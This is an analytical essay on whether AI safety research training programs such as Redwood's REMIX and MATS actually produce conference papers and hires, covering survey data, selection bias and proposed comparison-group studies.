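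This is only an illustration based on planned numbers. Fewer people may have come, some may have advised others instead of running a project, and some groups may have tried several behaviors before settling on one. Even with an exact count, one success would give only a rough estimate of the underlying rate. For one success in 25 independent projects, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 20%. The choice of example also introduces bias, since people discuss REMIX largely because it produced a good paper, and a similar program that produced none would attract much less attention.

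### A second NeurIPS paper

REMIX deserves some credit for another main-track paper from the same year, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. NeurIPS selected it as a spotlight, a distinction given to a minority of accepted papers. Conmy and colleagues write in their acknowledgements that the research could not have happened without Redwood's support through REMIX. They also thank someone who worked on an earlier prototype during the program.

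The paper is a poor example of newcomers' research, though. Four of the five authors did part of the work at Redwood. Two authors, Conmy and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, had contributed to Redwood's earlier interpretability research. The person who worked on the prototype is not an author. REMIX may have helped this paper a lot by providing money, early code and conversation, but that is different from teaching beginners to write a paper. If the paper is counted anyway, the illustrative success rate doubles, to between 8% and 20%.

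Two papers in a year compares well with Redwood's own record. By March 2023, outside critics counted only two Redwood papers accepted at conferences, from a staff of 6 to 15 researchers over two years. But Redwood gave publication a low priority and left many internal projects unpublished. Some REMIX groups may likewise have produced sound results they never wrote up for a conference.

### Criticism of the mentoring

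The same anonymous critics were harsher about REMIX itself. They reported that many of its projects had too little research mentorship and failed in ways Redwood could have foreseen and avoided. They also doubted that the program was worth running, even on optimistic assumptions, because Redwood planned to drop this line of research within about six months.

The critics' evidence about the projects came from private conversations. They did not list the projects, say how many had failed, or explain what they counted as failure, so a reader cannot check the claim. They were not complete outsiders, since they had seen some of Redwood's unpublished research and had shown Redwood a draft of their criticism.

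The greater-than preprint appeared about a month later. It shows that at least one project did not fail, though many others may have. It also fits the critics' explanation fairly well, because a program with dozens of participants could hardly have given every group a supervisor as well prepared as Variengien.

In a later exchange, the critics estimated that as much as 25% to 30% of Redwood's spending had gone to expanding projects, including REMIX, before Redwood had a research agenda it was confident in. They put Redwood's funding for its own operations at about $14 million. If the estimate refers to that sum, it comes to between $3.5 million and $4.2 million, but REMIX's share is unknown. The critics accepted that expanding early had been easier to defend when many people in AI safety thought the field had more money than it could use, before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in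 November 2022.

In reply, Redwood's chief executive conceded that trying to grow too quickly had been Redwood's most important error and had put stress on inexperienced managers. Two people at Redwood's main funder had raised the concern several times. The chief executive had worried that waiting for a clearer agenda would slow learning and deny people a chance to contribute, but now thought this reasoning was wrong. The chief executive disputed other points, including the critics' view of which Redwood research mattered most. The reply did not mention REMIX by name, so it neither confirms nor rebuts the claim about failed projects.

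Redwood's change of direction could also explain some of the missing papers. According to Shlegeris and Greenblatt, Redwood spent much of the first half of 2023 looking for problems where access to a model's internals would give a clear advantage over simpler methods. A REMIX group would have been turning its first results into a paper during those months. Hanna and Liu had university affiliations and a supervisor willing to continue. A group without that support might have stopped even if its results were promising.

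Shlegeris and Greenblatt also compared their attitude with Neel Nanda's. Nanda is an interpretability researcher who mentors at MATS, a longer-running AI safety research program. Shlegeris said Nanda wants to write papers that show something good happening, while Redwood was more inclined to ask whether the research had done what they originally hoped. Greenblatt thought Nanda's approach of picking out good projects for MATS participants was productive. Two programs that teach similar skills could therefore produce very different numbers of papers because their mentors want different things from the research.

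### Hiring as a result

Redwood also ran REMIX to find people to hire, and one report on recruitment is more favorable. Responding to the 2023 criticism, someone at ARC Evals (now METR), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, said its largest single source of hires was people who had attended Redwood's programs, applied to Redwood or worked there. At that point, three employees and two people on trial had come from this group.

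The writer disclosed close social ties to Redwood. A bigger problem is that the figure combines REMIX with Redwood's machine-learning bootcamp and with its applicants and former staff, so REMIX could account for anywhere from none to all of the five people. Still, five people was a lot for a young organization. If even one or two came through REMIX, the program may have been useful in a way that a count of papers doesn't measure.

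When an employer hires someone from a program, the program has added to the field only if that person would not have found a similar job anyway and the employer would not have found someone equally good. The program may still save the employer time, because admission to a selective program and a month of visible work help the employer judge a candidate.

### What MATS alumni reported

MATS is the most useful comparison because it has published survey results from several cohorts. It matches participants with experienced researchers. One alumnus described two uninterrupted months of research there, about twice the length of REMIX. In 2024, MATS reported on 72 alumni of its first four programs, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023.

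Of these alumni, 68% had published alignment research during or since the program. This figure and the 4% to 10% measure different things. The MATS figure counts people, so two scholars who wrote one paper together are both counted. It also includes anything they published in the months or years after the program, some of which may have had little to do with it. The most common type of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum, at 45%. The figure also includes conference and journal papers, but the share of alumni with a main-track conference paper could be much lower than 68%.

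Where a project is published can determine whether it counts as a conference-level result. In the same winter as REMIX, researchers at MATS found a circuit in a small four-layer model that predicts the names of arguments in the documentation of Python functions. They published it as a forum post. Conmy and colleagues then used both this circuit and the greater-than circuit as test cases for their algorithm, but only the greater-than finding would count as a conference-level result.

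The 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni, so there were about 157 in all. About 49 of them reported a publication. If none of the people who did not answer had published anything, the true share would be 49 of 157, or 31%. If all of them had, it would be 85%:

- lowest possible share = 0.46 × 0.68 = 31%
- highest possible share = 0.46 × 0.68 + 0.54 = 85%

Neither extreme is likely. People who have left the field probably have less reason to answer a survey about their progress in it, so the true figure is more likely to be below 68% than above it. Of those who answered, 78% were working on alignment, whether in a job, in an internship or independently.

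MATS also asked whether the publications would have happened without the program, and 78% of respondents answered "possibly" or "probably" not. The combined figure doesn't show how many gave each answer. If 70% said "possibly" and 8% said "probably", the survey would be weak evidence that MATS caused the publications. The evidence would be much stronger if the proportions were reversed.

Other answers suggest smaller effects. Among alumni, 10% said MATS sped up publication by more than six months, and 14% said it did so by one to six months. Only 8% thought it had made their publication much better. These answers are also guesses about what alumni would have done without the program, and many of the alumni were grateful to it.

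The survey gives some support to the critics' emphasis on mentoring. In it, 72% of alumni called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value. The mentors who helped least generally had very little time for their scholars or little experience of mentoring. But 82% of alumni said the same of their peers as they had of mentorship. REMIX put dozens of people in one building to work on similar problems with the same software, so it may have provided much of the benefit of peers even to groups with a busy or inexperienced supervisor.

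### The missing comparison group

Some MATS alumni were well on their way to a research career before they arrived. One in five had a doctorate, and another two in five had a master's degree. About 30% would have taken part without a stipend, although MATS was paying $4,800 a month by the summer of 2023. People this qualified and motivated are likely to do research in some form whether or not a particular program admits them.

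Participants' later success could be a misleading measure of a program's effect. Suppose a program admits the 50 strongest of 500 applicants. Without the program, 30% of those 50 would have published a conference paper within two years, compared with 5% of the rest. The program raises the participants' rate to 35%. Anyone who compares that with the 5% rate among rejected applicants may credit the program with a gain of 30 percentage points, when it added only 5.

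In 2026 an evaluation specialist with no stake in the field examined what 17 AI safety talent programs, including MATS and Anthropic's fellowship for outside researchers, had published about their own results. None had published a comparison group, not even a simple follow-up of people it had turned down. Only two, one of them MATS, gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. None had said before a cohort began what it would count as success. The programs that discussed their counterfactual effect relied on asking participants.

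The specialist suspected that MATS might be measuring how well it selects people and reporting this as the program's effect, and the MATS survey can't rule this out. The same doubt applies to REMIX, which also selected its participants, and especially to Hanna, who was probably not new to the field.

A MATS staff member replied that the program's main goal is to get talented people into AI safety as fast as possible, and that it deliberately picks the strongest applicants, whether or not they would otherwise have left the field. On this view, a program can be worth its cost if it brings a paper forward by a few months. This is a fair defense of MATS, but if capable people would have written the same papers half a year later, then short programs speed up conference-level research more than they make it possible.

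The staff member also pointed out that a major funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had investigated MATS's impact in detail but had not published the results. The investigation may well be better informed than any public survey, but other people cannot use it to judge the program until they can read it.

### Studies that would give a better answer

The simplest improvement would be to look up what happened to rejected applicants. Conference proceedings and professional profiles are public, so this would not depend on survey responses. The comparison would favor the program, since its organizers chose the applicants they thought were best. Even so, if rejected applicants published nearly as often as participants, it would be hard to argue that the program made a large difference.

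A fairer comparison is between applicants just above the admission cutoff and those just below it, since programs often turn away applicants who look almost identical to the last ones they accept. If the chance of publishing rises smoothly with an applicant's score except for a jump at the cutoff, the program probably caused the jump. Economists have used this method, called a regression discontinuity design, to study research grants and startup accelerators.

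It works best if small differences in score mean little, and there is some evidence that they do. A senior AI safety researcher who looked back at early ratings of 60 junior researchers found that the average rating had hardly changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The two who turned out strongest had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

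However, this design measures the effect only on borderline applicants. Someone who helps run ML4Good, another training program, objected that a cohort of 15 is run mainly for its best three members, who may go on to achieve more than the other 12 combined. A comparison at the cutoff would leave them out. The specialist answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the program may make more difference to borderline ones. A study of borderline applicants alone can't show which of them is right.

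Randomizing some offers would deal with hidden differences between applicants more directly. A program could admit its clear favorites, then fill, say, 20 remaining places by lottery from 40 applicants it considers about equally good. Any large difference later found between those who won a place and those who didn't would be due to the program or to chance. If the organizers explained the rules beforehand, the lottery might be at least as fair as a ranking that is partly noise.

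The MATS staff member resisted randomization because mentors volunteer their time, choose their own scholars and want only the best. Weaker choices could waste the time of mentors, who are scarcer than good applicants. The most important results also tend to appear 6 to 18 months after a program ends, which seemed a long wait to someone who expects human-level AI within a few years. These are serious objections to a lottery, but they have little force against following up past applicants, because that would not change who gets in or take up mentors' time, and the 6 to 18 months have already passed for earlier cohorts.

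Sample size is a harder problem. Suppose 10% of similar applicants would publish a main-track paper without a program and 20% would with it. A standard randomized trial would need about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this doubling. REMIX planned for no more than 50 participants in total, and a regression discontinuity study usually needs more people than a trial does. Several programs would have to combine their data and agree on what counts as success before anyone looked at the results. Ideally, someone who didn't know which applicants had been admitted would classify the outcomes.

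ML4Good responded to the 2026 criticism by publishing its own impact assessment, with a response rate and a full cost per outcome, and its staff aim to add a comparison group for their next cohort. Redwood could take a smaller but useful step for REMIX by listing the projects that participants started and what became of each one. This would replace the guess of 10 to 25 projects with an actual success rate, but it would not show what the same people would have done elsewhere.
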